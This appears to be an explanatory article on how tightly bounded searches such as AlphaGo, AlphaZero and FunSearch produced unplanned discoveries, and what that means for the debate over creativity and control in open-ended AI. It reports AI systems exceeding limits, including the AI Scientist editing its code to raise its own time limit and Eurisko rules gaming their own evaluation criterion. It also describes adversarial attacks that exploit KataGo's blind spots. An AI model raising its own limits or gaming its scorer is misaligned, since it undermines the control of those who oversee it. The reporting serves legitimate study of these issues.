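# Surprising discoveries from search confined to narrow formal domains

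## What is a confined search, and why does it matter whether one can surprise us?

Many problems in artificial intelligence can be treated as search, in which a program generates possible answers, checks how good they are, and uses the results to decide what to try next. In a confined search, people decide beforehand what the program may try, how each attempt is scored, and what the program can affect outside its own calculations. Board games are the standard example. The rules of Go fit on a page, a computer can apply them without judgement, and the moves affect nothing beyond the board. Even so, such searches have found moves, algorithms and mathematical constructions that the programs' designers did not foresee and that, in some cases, experts did not know.

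Four systems from the company DeepMind (Google DeepMind since 2023) supply the central examples.

| System | Year | What it searched | What scored the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 2016 | Legal moves in the board game Go | The rules for winning |
| AlphaZero | 2018 | Legal moves in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) | The rules for winning |
| AlphaDev | 2023 | Short sequences of processor instructions that sort a list | Tests of correctness and speed |
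| FunSearch | 2023 | Short programs that build mathematical objects | A program that checks and measures the object |

Discoveries made by confined searches bear on a dispute about AI safety. If a search can find only what its designers foresaw, then every limit on an AI system rules out some discoveries, and a system with tight enough limits would discover nothing. But if confined searches do find unforeseen things, limits may prevent fewer discoveries than they seem to.

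### The parts of a search

In 1961 the British researchers Donald Michie and Roger Chambers built a machine out of 304 matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Each box stood for one board layout the machine could face on its turn, with rotations and mirror images counted as one. The boxes held coloured beads, and each colour stood for an empty square. To choose a move, the operator shook the box for the current layout and saw which bead rolled to the front. After a win, the operator returned the beads that had been played and added three more of the same colour to each box. After a draw, the operator returned the beads and added one more to each box. After a loss, the operator kept the beads, so those moves came up less often in later games.

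The later systems have the same parts. The search space is the set of all candidates a search could produce, which for the matchboxes means every way of choosing a move for each of the 304 layouts. The evaluator is the procedure that scores a candidate, here by playing the game out and checking who has three in a row. The objective is what the search should achieve according to that score, here a win or, failing that, a draw. Adding and removing beads is a simple form of reinforcement learning. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, describes reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward through repeated trial and error.

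AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaDev also learn from reward, but they use a neural network instead of matchboxes because Go has too many positions for each to have its own box. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers a little at a time to make choices that led to good results more likely.

FunSearch gets its candidates from a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. The model can write programs because its training text includes code. It writes variations on earlier programs, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each one, and the better programs are used as starting points for the next round. The method works even though many of the model's proposals are worthless, because the evaluator discards them.

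### What people can confine

Noughts and crosses is a formal domain because its rules specify the permitted steps and the scoring so completely that a computer can apply both without judgement. The matchbox machine is also confined in its contact with the world. These three kinds of confinement often go together in games, but they are independent, so a system can have two without the third.

The first kind of limit is on which steps the search may take. The boxes hold beads only for empty squares, so the machine cannot play on an occupied one and has no need to learn not to. The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that writes and runs its own machine-learning experiments, had much looser limits of this kind. Its developers gave it two hours for each run, but they also let it edit its experiment code, which allowed it to change the time limit. Dharna and colleagues recount that when one run hit the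 limit, the system raised it to four hours, although its developers would have expected it to make the code faster.

Scoring can be loose in the same way. The matchboxes cannot change the rule that three in a row wins, and in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) argue that AI-assisted discovery has advanced fastest where the standard of success is likewise automatic, easy to apply, and supplied from outside. They contrast this with Eurisko, a program described by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat in 1983. Eurisko could revise its own rules of thumb, including those for judging which ideas were worth pursuing. Some of its rules then scored well by manipulating the criterion that was supposed to judge them.

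A search with fixed steps and a fixed score can still do damage if its steps move something physical. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a controller for the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. The controller kept the plasma stable, as its reward required, but it used coils that engineers had installed for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new and asked the team not to use it again. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) write in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that the danger grows when a system acts directly on its surroundings. They noted that the leading systems of the kind they studied still worked in narrow simulations at the time.

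A search is fully confined only when people have fixed in advance what steps it can take, how its results are scored and what contact it has with the world. Many systems called "narrow" meet only one or two of these conditions.

### Three senses of surprise

In 1843, before anyone had built a computer, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing replied in 1950 by recasting her objection as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014) connects this exchange to a formal test from 2001, which a machine passes only if its designer cannot explain how it produced its output. One criticism is that no machine could pass, because anyone able to build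 the machine could also, given time, explain what it did.

That criticism seems right, but a confined search can still lead to discoveries, because a designer who can explain a result afterwards may not have planned it, expected it, or known that it was possible.

Surprise also depends on who is surprised. *Automating Creativity* (2024) measures novelty against the concepts that already exist and surprise against somebody's expectations, whether those of the machine, its creator or its users. For the results of a search, three claims need separate evidence:

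- The designers did not plan the result.
- Experts in the field did not know it.
- No record contains it, whether a publication, an archive of games or a forgotten piece of software.

The matchbox machine satisfies the first. After about 15 games against Michie, it had abandoned every opening except the corners, and nobody had put that preference into the boxes. It could not satisfy the second, because people already knew how to play noughts and crosses perfectly. The third is the easiest to assert carelessly and the hardest to establish, because it is a claim about everything anyone has ever written down.

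A case from quantum optics shows that a result can be unplanned and astonish its developer without being entirely new. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual experiments from a fixed set of lasers, crystals and other laboratory parts. It looked for complicated forms of entanglement, a quantum link that ties the states of several particles together. Krenn had allowed it two sources of photon pairs, each able to produce three correlated states, so he assumed that the entanglement could have at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. A week later the program had found a state with 10. Krenn told Dharna and colleagues that it took days of discussion with his doctoral adviser, Anton Zeilinger, to work out that the program had rediscovered a technique from a famous experiment of the early 1990s, which Krenn had not known about. The technique had been in print for over twenty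 years, but nobody had connected it with this kind of entanglement, and Krenn's group went on to extend the idea by hand to many other cases.

Whether a result counts as a discovery or a rediscovery can depend only on its date. The same collection describes learning programs that repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma against the same opponent. In this game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. One program independently arrived at a family of extortionate strategies that theorists had published roughly a decade earlier. If it had run before they published, the strategies would have counted as a machine's discovery.

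### Directed and open-ended search

Krenn's program and the matchboxes each had a target. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) call this directed search, in which the designer writes down an objective that reflects the desired outcome and the program optimises it. Open-ended search is meant to keep producing new and interesting things without a fixed final goal. Its designer sets up conditions under which invention might continue and observes the results. The model is biological evolution, which selects only for survival and reproduction but produced human intelligence, among many other things.

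The case for giving up a fixed goal comes largely from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman's book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). They argue that the stepping stones to an ambitious result seldom resemble it, so a search that keeps only what scores well against the final objective will discard them.

Open-ended search gives designers less direct influence over the outcome, and Ecoffet and colleagues describe this loss in terms of three levels. The top level is what the designers really want, including that nobody gets hurt. The second is the explicit incentives that drive the search. In a directed search these two nearly match; for example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search the explicit incentive is more like a guess about which conditions will lead to something useful. If the search produces agents that learn, those agents acquire their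 own incentives, which form a third level. These can conflict with the incentives that drove the search, as when human beings, whom evolution selected for reproduction, invented birth control.

Researchers disagree about how to classify the four DeepMind systems. Cao and Yang place FunSearch among systems that search a fixed space with a fixed standard of success, and they group AlphaZero with it. Hughes and colleagues call AlphaGo open-ended, though narrow, because they define a system as open-ended if an observer keeps finding its output both new and learnable. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the risks of open-ended AI, also count FunSearch among open-ended methods. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects what the four cases can be evidence for. If open-ended search means giving up a fixed space and standard of success, then success within them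 is weaker evidence about open-ended search.

### Creativity against control

Ecoffet and colleagues describe a basic tension between creativity and control, and illustrate it with two imaginary societies that want to develop the same technology. In the first, scientists study whatever interests them and publish everything. In the second, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may share. The second society seems likely to stifle the progress it wants. The first may well develop the technology, but it may also develop better biological weapons and publish the details for anyone to read.

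Ecoffet and colleagues find mixed evidence in nature. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can shape the products of an open-ended process after the fact. But cane toads, released in Australia to solve a particular problem, devastated local ecosystems without solving it. Ecoffet and colleagues do not claim to know whether the tension can be resolved productively, and they offer few firm recommendations.

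Later writers have restated this problem more often than they have solved it. Hughes and colleagues say that no one has yet solved how to steer an open-ended system towards an objective while keeping it open-ended. Cao and Yang hold that a system able to revise its own standards of success would be hard to constrain precisely because it would be open-ended. *Heterogeneous Agent Cohorts for Safe Open-Ended Exploration with Runtime Constraint Memory* (2026) gives an example of the drawback of constraint: an AI agent for chemistry with rigid safety instructions may refuse to propose any unconventional reaction conditions and so miss new chemical pathways.

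Sheth and colleagues describe a more sceptical view, which they oppose, that open-ended systems are by nature difficult to constrain, and that attempts to make them safe may either fail or be so restrictive that they undermine the benefits of open-ended AI. Sheth and colleagues reply that they want people to analyse the risks early, rather than place broad limits on development. They think early analysis would preserve the benefits and prevent clumsier regulation later. They do accept that there is a trade-off, and treat speed, novelty and safety as goals that no system can maximise together.

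The sceptics are making two complaints, and they call for different replies. One is that the limits will not hold. The other is that limits which do hold will leave nothing worth having. AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaDev and FunSearch bear most directly on the second complaint, and they suggest an argument against it in three numbered premises, the third of which is meant to follow from the first two:

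1. People bounded these searches tightly.
2. The searches still produced innovations that nobody had planned.
3. So bounding a search need not destroy its creativity.

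## What did AlphaGo and its successors find in Go that people had missed?

The best-known evidence that a tightly bounded search can produce something unplanned comes from Go. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones stay in place unless the opponent captures a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Rulebooks for the modern game go back to the sixth century, and professionals have developed extensive theory about good play, so a program had little chance of finding something new by accident.

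Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, and before AlphaGo no program could reliably tell who was ahead halfway through a game. Speed alone would not have helped. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined some 200 million positions a second, while AlphaGo examined about 60,000. AlphaGo needed far fewer because it had learned which ones were worth examining.

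### How the program chooses a move

AlphaGo combines two neural networks with a tree search, which explores possible continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes a policy network that proposes moves and a value network that predicts the winner. The policy network assigns each legal move a probability, called the prior, before any look-ahead. Good priors let the search spend little effort on most moves, and good value estimates let it stop long before the end of the game.

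AlphaGo first learned from thousands of games between human experts, then improved through self-play (playing against copies of itself). According to Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, it played hundreds of thousands of these games, and training reinforced whatever had led to wins.

To choose a move, AlphaGo builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating four steps many thousands of times:

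1. Start from the current position and follow the tree, picking the highest-scoring move at each point, until a position comes up that the search has not yet examined.
2. Use the policy network to give each legal move in that new position a prior.
3. Use the value network to estimate the chance of winning from there. (The 2016 version also played the position out quickly to the end and mixed in the result.)
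4. Carry the estimate back up the path, and update the average value and the number of visits for every move along it.

When the time is up, the program plays the move with the most visits. The score in step 1 comes from this rule:

score = Q + c·P·√N/(1+n)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, given here as a chance of winning between 0 and 1. P is the move's prior. N is the number of times the search has visited the position where the move is available, and n is the number of those visits on which it tried the move. The designers set the constant c, which controls how much the search explores.

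Q is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus, which is larger for moves that the policy network rates as probable or that the search has hardly tried. Each visit to a move shrinks its bonus, while the bonus of a move that isn't being visited grows slowly as N grows, so the search can still try a move that the policy network rates as very improbable. Suppose that c = 5, the position has had 10,000 visits, and an unvisited move starts with the value of the position itself, 0.52.

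| | Improbable move | Favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, P | 0.0001 | 0.4 |
| Visits, n | 0 | 6,000 |
| Value, Q | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Bonus | 5 × 0.0001 × 100 / 1 = 0.05 | 5 × 0.4 × 100 / 6,001 ≈ 0.033 |
| Score | 0.57 | about 0.553 |

The search therefore tries the improbable move next, which halves the move's bonus. Whether the search soon returns to the move depends on the value network's rating of the resulting position. If the rating is 0.60, the move's score becomes 0.625 and the search returns to it immediately. If the rating is 0.40, the score drops to 0.425 and the search tries other moves for a long time. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any of AlphaGo's games.

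The size of the search also matters. After only 1,000 visits, 600 of them to the favourite, the improbable move would score about 0.536 against the favourite's 0.625, and the search would not have explored it. A program with good priors and a small search will mostly play the moves its policy network already rates as likely.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. AlphaGo's move 37 in game two was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it down towards the edge of the board. David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, recalls in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that Go players learn to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played one on the fifth, which by traditional reckoning lets the opponent take too much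 territory along the edge.

Silver says some players suspected that the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. In DeepMind's London office, a colleague explaining the game to the others stopped talking, then tried to work out why the program had chosen the move. The group discussed it for an hour or two. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but he said this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

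Accounts of the match often give the move a probability of one in ten thousand. The best source for the figure is a post that DeepMind published that month, which the website History of Information reproduces. The post gives it, "based on our data", as the chance that a human would play the move. DeepMind's current page says only that the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of "being used", which could suggest that AlphaGo itself nearly played something else. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) uses the original meaning, which fits AlphaGo's design because its policy network had learned from human games.

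So the figure measures how unusual the move was for a human player, not how good it was, and it can't show that nobody had ever played one like it. DeepMind's post gives the same odds for move 78, which Lee played in game four, the only game AlphaGo lost.

Move 37's contribution to the win is less certain than the usual story implies. Silver credits it with winning the game, and Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) analyzed the game with KataGo, a 2019 program that plays far better than any human. By KataGo's estimate, AlphaGo's chances of winning rose most sharply at move 50. If the count starts at one, that move was Lee's, so the jump probably reflects an error by him.

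Move 37 could still be a good move. KataGo's estimates are already based on good play from both sides, so a strong move that it predicted barely changes them. But the analysis is evidence against the idea that one inspired move decided the game.

AlphaGo was not certain to find Move 37. In the blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey argues that the program must have learned the value of such a move during self-play. Training involves chance, and a second AlphaGo trained on the same human games might never have explored that kind of move. The discoveries made by this kind of search depend partly on luck, even when the rules and scoring are fixed.

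Move 37 clearly meets the weakest standard of novelty, which is that AlphaGo's designers did not plan it. The reaction of professionals is good evidence that it also went against expert knowledge. Showing that it meets the strongest standard, that no record contains the idea, would require searching old games for comparable shoulder hits. The probability estimate and the commentators' surprise are not enough to establish this.

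### AlphaGo Zero and the corner sequences

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, trained without any human games. It began with random moves and improved only through self-play, with the winner determined by the rules of Go. It therefore could not have been recombining human ideas, as a sceptic could still say of AlphaGo, which had started from human games.

Tree search also helps train the networks. The program plays itself, using the search to choose moves. Training then adjusts the policy network to imitate the results of the search, and the value network to predict who won. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) briefly explains the very similar procedure used by KataGo. In the example above, if the improbable move received 3,000 of the 10,000 visits, training would push its prior from 0.0001 towards 0.3. The next search would consider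 that move from the start and could look for something better still. Silver describes the process as millions of very small discoveries stacked on top of each other.

AlphaGo Zero was much stronger than any human player. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) cites an Elo rating of 5,185 for the program, whereas no human has gone above 3,900. Taken literally, that gap means a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600. The estimate is indirect, because a program at this level can only get a meaningful rating by playing other programs.

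Go players memorise joseki, standard corner sequences that both sides consider fair. According to Silver, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered human joseki during its 40 days of training. It later dropped some of them, including one built around a knight's-move pincer (an attack on a stone from the side), and replaced them with sequences that people did not know. Professionals now study and play the new sequences.

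The rediscoveries suggest that human theory was largely sound, because a system with no access to it reached the same sequences. AlphaGo Zero also found the joseki it later abandoned, and dropped them when it found something that won more often, so its unusual starting point cannot explain why it stopped playing them. Silver's account is an insider's recollection, though. The study of human games is a more independent check on whether the programs found new ideas, since professionals would have had little reason to change their play if the programs had only executed familiar ideas more accurately.

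### What professionals learned

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game, and built two indices.

The Decision Quality Index is 100% minus the difference in estimated win rate between the move KataGo would have chosen and the player's move. If KataGo's move has an estimated win rate of 55% and the player's has 52%, the player scores 97%. The Novelty Index is 60 minus the number of the first move that makes a game's sequence different from every earlier game in the database. A game that first differs at move 10 scores 50.

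The quality of human play had changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo, then rose sharply. Novelty also rose, although the index used to measure it had been falling and would be expected to keep falling, because a new sequence becomes harder to play early in a game as the database grows.

Shin and colleagues then asked whether the two changes were connected. They estimated how move quality varied with the period and with whether a move was the novel one in its game, controlling for player and stage of the game. Before the AI programs arrived, novel moves scored 0.608 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.598 points and novel moves improved by 0.515 points more than that, which reduced the gap to about 0.093 points.

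Moves that departed from known play had been worse on average than familiar ones, and that gap nearly disappeared. But the coefficients do not show that new moves became better than familiar ones on average. The comparison also counts only the first departure from known play in each game as novel. It groups every later move with the familiar ones, even though those moves also belong to a sequence nobody had played.

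Players might simply have memorised what the programs played. Shin and colleagues tested this in five ways:

- They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The quality of the remaining moves still rose.
- They looked at later stages of the opening. By move 21, 99% of games had left the record, so players could hardly have memorised the position in front of them, but quality improved for moves 21 to 50 as well.
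- They examined replies to an opponent's first departure from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would stop being useful. These replies had improved too.
- They measured novelty using only new moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and it still increased.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the database, dated just before the programs' arrival, so that copied moves would no longer count as new. The trend in novelty hardly changed.

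Together these results make pure memorisation unlikely, though some of the tests are weaker than they look. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be its second choice, or the favourite of a different program that the player had studied. The 600,000 moves are also a small sample of what players could have seen in years of practice with these tools. Copying does seem to have played some part. *PGD* (2022), which introduces a large dataset of professional games, finds that after 2016 agreement with AI moves rose steeply in the first 50 moves and much less later in the game, where imitation is harder.

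A larger problem is that a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the cause. Anything else that changed professional Go around 2016 would affect the same numbers, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether AI increased novelty and whether novelty improved play. Cerioli and colleagues measured how strongly the fates of separate groups and disputed areas depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This interdependence peaked in 2016–2019, but some of the change in style came before AlphaGo. The rise began around 2008, when programs using an earlier form of tree search were already improving.

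*Computers and chess masters*, a review, describes two studies that strengthen the case that Go programs caused human play to improve. In the first, the quality of play stayed fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning came out, and then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years. This timing suggests that players improved more from training with a program at home than from the shock of Lee's defeat. The second study was much closer to an experiment, because it compared Korean professionals with players doing military service over the same period, who had no access to such a program. The players in the army did not improve significantly, while their peers did.

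Beheim studied 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024, focusing mostly on the first two moves. The distribution of these openings shifted abruptly in 2018, then went back to changing at its earlier pace. Moves three to five followed the same pattern. When Beheim compared the first 50 moves of games, he found that existing families of openings had expanded somewhat but no new ones had appeared, whereas young Japanese professionals in the 1930s had introduced several.

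This is compatible with what Shin and colleagues found. A game can begin with the same two corner stones as thousands of others and still diverge from every earlier recorded game at move 10, with a joseki (a standard corner sequence) that nobody played before 2016. The programs seem to have changed many local judgements within a framework that human players had already worked out.

### What the programs missed

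Much of this evidence relies on KataGo to evaluate play, and KataGo has serious blind spots. Wang and colleagues found them by training a second program, which they call an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. It ran its own tree search but used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies. Like any other player, it could only place stones or pass.

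Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo's policy network playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, when the scoring rules for computer Go favoured the adversary. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

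They then repeated the training against the corrected version and got a different attack. The new adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, quietly surrounds it, and captures the whole ring. It also works against the original KataGo, and giving KataGo more time to search helps only gradually:

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
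| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good home hardware.

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The selection rule helps to explain why more search does little to fix this. If the value network rates the ring as safe, every visit that ends before the capture adds the same wrong value to Q. The search corrects the error only when it follows the right line far enough to reach positions that the network evaluates correctly.

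The adversary is otherwise so weak at Go that human amateurs beat it. KataGo had trained against versions of itself, which presumably rarely played this way. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned the attack without help from a computer. Playing online, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the attack against several leading programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

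Players had used KataGo as an opponent and a teacher since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of no earlier case of anyone exploiting the weakness. Their adversary, also a search confined to Go, found something that human experts had missed, as had the strongest programs in years of superhuman play.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the new version at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, still by capturing rings.

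In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three broader defences. They trained KataGo on hand-made examples of the attack, trained it against a succession of new adversaries, and replaced its network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the ring. An exception, which the project's website *Adversarial policies in Go* calls the "gift" attack, leads KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. Still, finding the new attacks took more computing power than beating an undefended KataGo, according to *Beyond the board*, a post about the same experiments.

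## What did AlphaZero find in chess, and could grandmasters learn it?

AlphaZero applied AlphaGo Zero's method, self-play guided by tree search, to chess and shogi as well as Go. Novelty is harder in chess because professionals had been preparing with superhuman chess programs for years before AlphaZero. A new program could surprise them only with something that both human theory and the existing programs had missed. Chess is also the game in which researchers have most directly tested whether people can learn ideas from a self-taught program.

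### What the program was given

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists all the chess knowledge AlphaZero was given. The program had the rules, including how each piece moves, when a game ends and who has won. Its network received the board as a grid. The developers also used the typical number of legal moves to set how much randomness to add during training, and they declared very long games drawn.

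AlphaZero trained without human games, a book of opening moves or values for the pieces. Its only score was the result of each game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. By contrast, Stockfish, the open-source engine it later played, judged positions by features that experts had designed, such as pawn structure and king safety.

AlphaZero started with random moves and played 44 million games against itself. Training took about nine hours, with 5,000 specialised chips producing games at the same time. A single chip would have needed about five years.

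### The matches against Stockfish

DeepMind staged two main matches. The first appears in the 2017 preprint and the second in the version published in *Science* in December 2018, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues.

| | First match | Second match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
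| Stockfish's memory for positions already examined | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score, with a draw as half a point | 64% | 57.5% |

According to chess24, computer chess enthusiasts complained that Stockfish had too little memory and an unusual number of processor cores in the first match. They also disliked the fixed minute per move, since an engine with a time limit for the whole game can spend longer on difficult positions.

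Most of the objections to the first match didn't apply to the second. Stockfish ran on 44 cores, as in the computer championship it had won in 2016, and it could look up perfect play in simple endgames. AlphaZero still won clearly, although its lead shrank from about 100 Elo points to about 50. Stronger play on both sides produces more draws, which narrow the rating gap, so the smaller lead doesn't prove that the first match was unfair.

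Pete (2018), in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, reports that in other DeepMind tests AlphaZero won even when Stockfish had ten times as much thinking time, and that Stockfish came out ahead only when it had thirty times as much. With a strong opening book, Stockfish won a substantial number of games as White but still lost the match.

AlphaZero and Stockfish ran on different kinds of hardware, and there is no agreed way to equalise them. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, so a comparison by positions examined strongly favours AlphaZero, while a comparison by arithmetic operations performed might not. DeepMind also ran the matches itself and, according to ChessBase, released only 210 of the games. Still, AlphaZero was clearly at least as strong as the best engines of its day, so its choice of moves is worth studying.

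### The style that players noticed

Beginners learn to count material by giving a pawn one point, a knight or bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine. AlphaZero often gave up material early for benefits that came only much later. In *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), DeepMind's own account of the matches, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler describes how AlphaZero keeps its own pieces mobile and restricts its opponent's. *Game Changer*, which Sadler wrote with Natasha Regan, devotes a chapter to another habit, advancing the pawn on the edge of the board towards the enemy king.

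One game from the first match shows all of this. AlphaZero, playing White, let Stockfish win a pawn on move 8. Between moves 31 and 42, AlphaZero advanced its right-hand edge pawn until the pawn stood close to Stockfish's king and guarded the square directly in front of it. Stockfish's queen then captured another pawn. AlphaZero attacked the queen with a rook, and the queen retreated into the corner beside its king.

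On move 47 AlphaZero gave up a rook for a knight, which left it behind by the usual count of piece values, 21 points to 25. Two moves later it placed its other rook so that Stockfish's queen had only two legal moves. The queen could move next to the king, where the edge pawn would take it, or capture the rook, which AlphaZero's queen defended. For seven moves Stockfish moved other pieces while its queen, worth nine of its 25 points, stayed where it was. Stockfish then gave up the queen for the rook and soon lost.

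The material count failed here because it gives a trapped queen the same value as a free one. Stockfish's evaluation included mobility, but as one hand-tuned term among many. AlphaZero had no such terms and estimated the game's result from the whole position.

Stockfish might have defended better with more time, so this game alone is weak evidence that the plan is strong. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built to reproduce AlphaZero's success, provides better evidence. Pete observes that both programs learned to place lone advanced pawns that restrict the opponent's pieces. The programs share a method, so they are not fully independent, but the habit was evidently not just an accident of one training run.

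*Game changer* (Keene, 2019), a review of the book, likens AlphaZero's style to that of Garry Kasparov, world champion from 1985 to 2000: aggressive, ready to sacrifice, and careful of its own king. Kasparov also saw the resemblance. Sadler compared the games to finding "the secret notebooks of some great player from the past". These are descriptions of a familiar kind of chess played unusually well. The surprise was mostly that a machine played this way, since people had expected machines to approach perfection through long, dry manoeuvring. AlphaZero departed further from human theory in shogi. Yoshiharu Habu, one of the game's greatest players, singled out how it moved its king to the centre of the board, which shogi players consider dangerous.

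### How much was rediscovery

AlphaZero rediscovered a lot that chess players already knew. Silver and colleagues searched its training games for the 12 openings that appear most often in a large database of human games, and found that it had discovered all 12 and played each frequently. According to ChessBase, by the end of training AlphaZero's favourite first three moves for each side led to the Berlin Defence, which top professionals already used and which has a reputation for being dull.

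McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used linear probes to look for human chess concepts inside the network. For each position, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, with the weights chosen to predict a human concept, such as how safe the king is. If the probe predicts well on positions that weren't used to choose the weights, the network contains that information in a simple form.

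The team applied such probes to positions from about 100,000 human games and found many human concepts in the network that were absent before training. According to The Decoder's *AlphaZero learns human concepts*, the network first learned the value of the pieces. It then learned basic opening knowledge in a short stretch of training and refined it over hundreds of thousands of further steps. Vladimir Kramnik, another former world champion, analysed how its openings developed.

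Like AlphaGo Zero's rediscovery of joseki, this suggests that much of human theory is sound. But we can't tell from it what share of AlphaZero's knowledge was rediscovery. Each probe looks only for a concept humans have already named, such as king safety, so the probes would have missed anything in the network that has no human name.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), by Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, reports signs of such a remainder in a different program, a network that plays at grandmaster level without search. Probes recognised concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but only 50–65% in its deep ones. Guessing would score 50%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network drifts towards "alien" representations as it gets closer to choosing a move.

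A more mundane explanation is that the last layers of the network have to produce a move, and may drop information they no longer need. The same study gives a reason to doubt how well the network had learned the human concepts. Probes trained on ordinary chess recognised a well-placed knight in 84% of cases there, but in only 72% in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting places of the pieces.

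### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Players had been learning from AlphaZero informally since its first games appeared. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said it had inspired changes in his own play. But people who study published games may pick up only what they were already close to understanding. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) set out to find ideas in the network that do not appear in human games, and then to teach them to players.

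They treat a concept as a direction in the network's activations. Suppose z⁺ stands for the activations in a position where the concept is present, and z⁻ for those in a comparable position where it is absent. The method looks for a list of weights v that satisfies

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

for as many such pairs as possible, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. It also keeps the sum of the absolute weights small, which pushes most of them to zero and leaves a concept that depends on few activations. If a network had only three activations, and the first was always higher when the concept was present, then v = (1, 0, 0) would do. Finding the weights is a convex optimisation problem, which means that the computer cannot get stuck on a solution that merely looks best among its neighbours.

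Schut and colleagues' method doesn't require anyone to name a concept beforehand. They used AlphaZero's training history to select complicated positions, then compared the line of play its search chose with lines it rejected. This comparison produced weights that describe something the chosen line has and the rejected lines lack.

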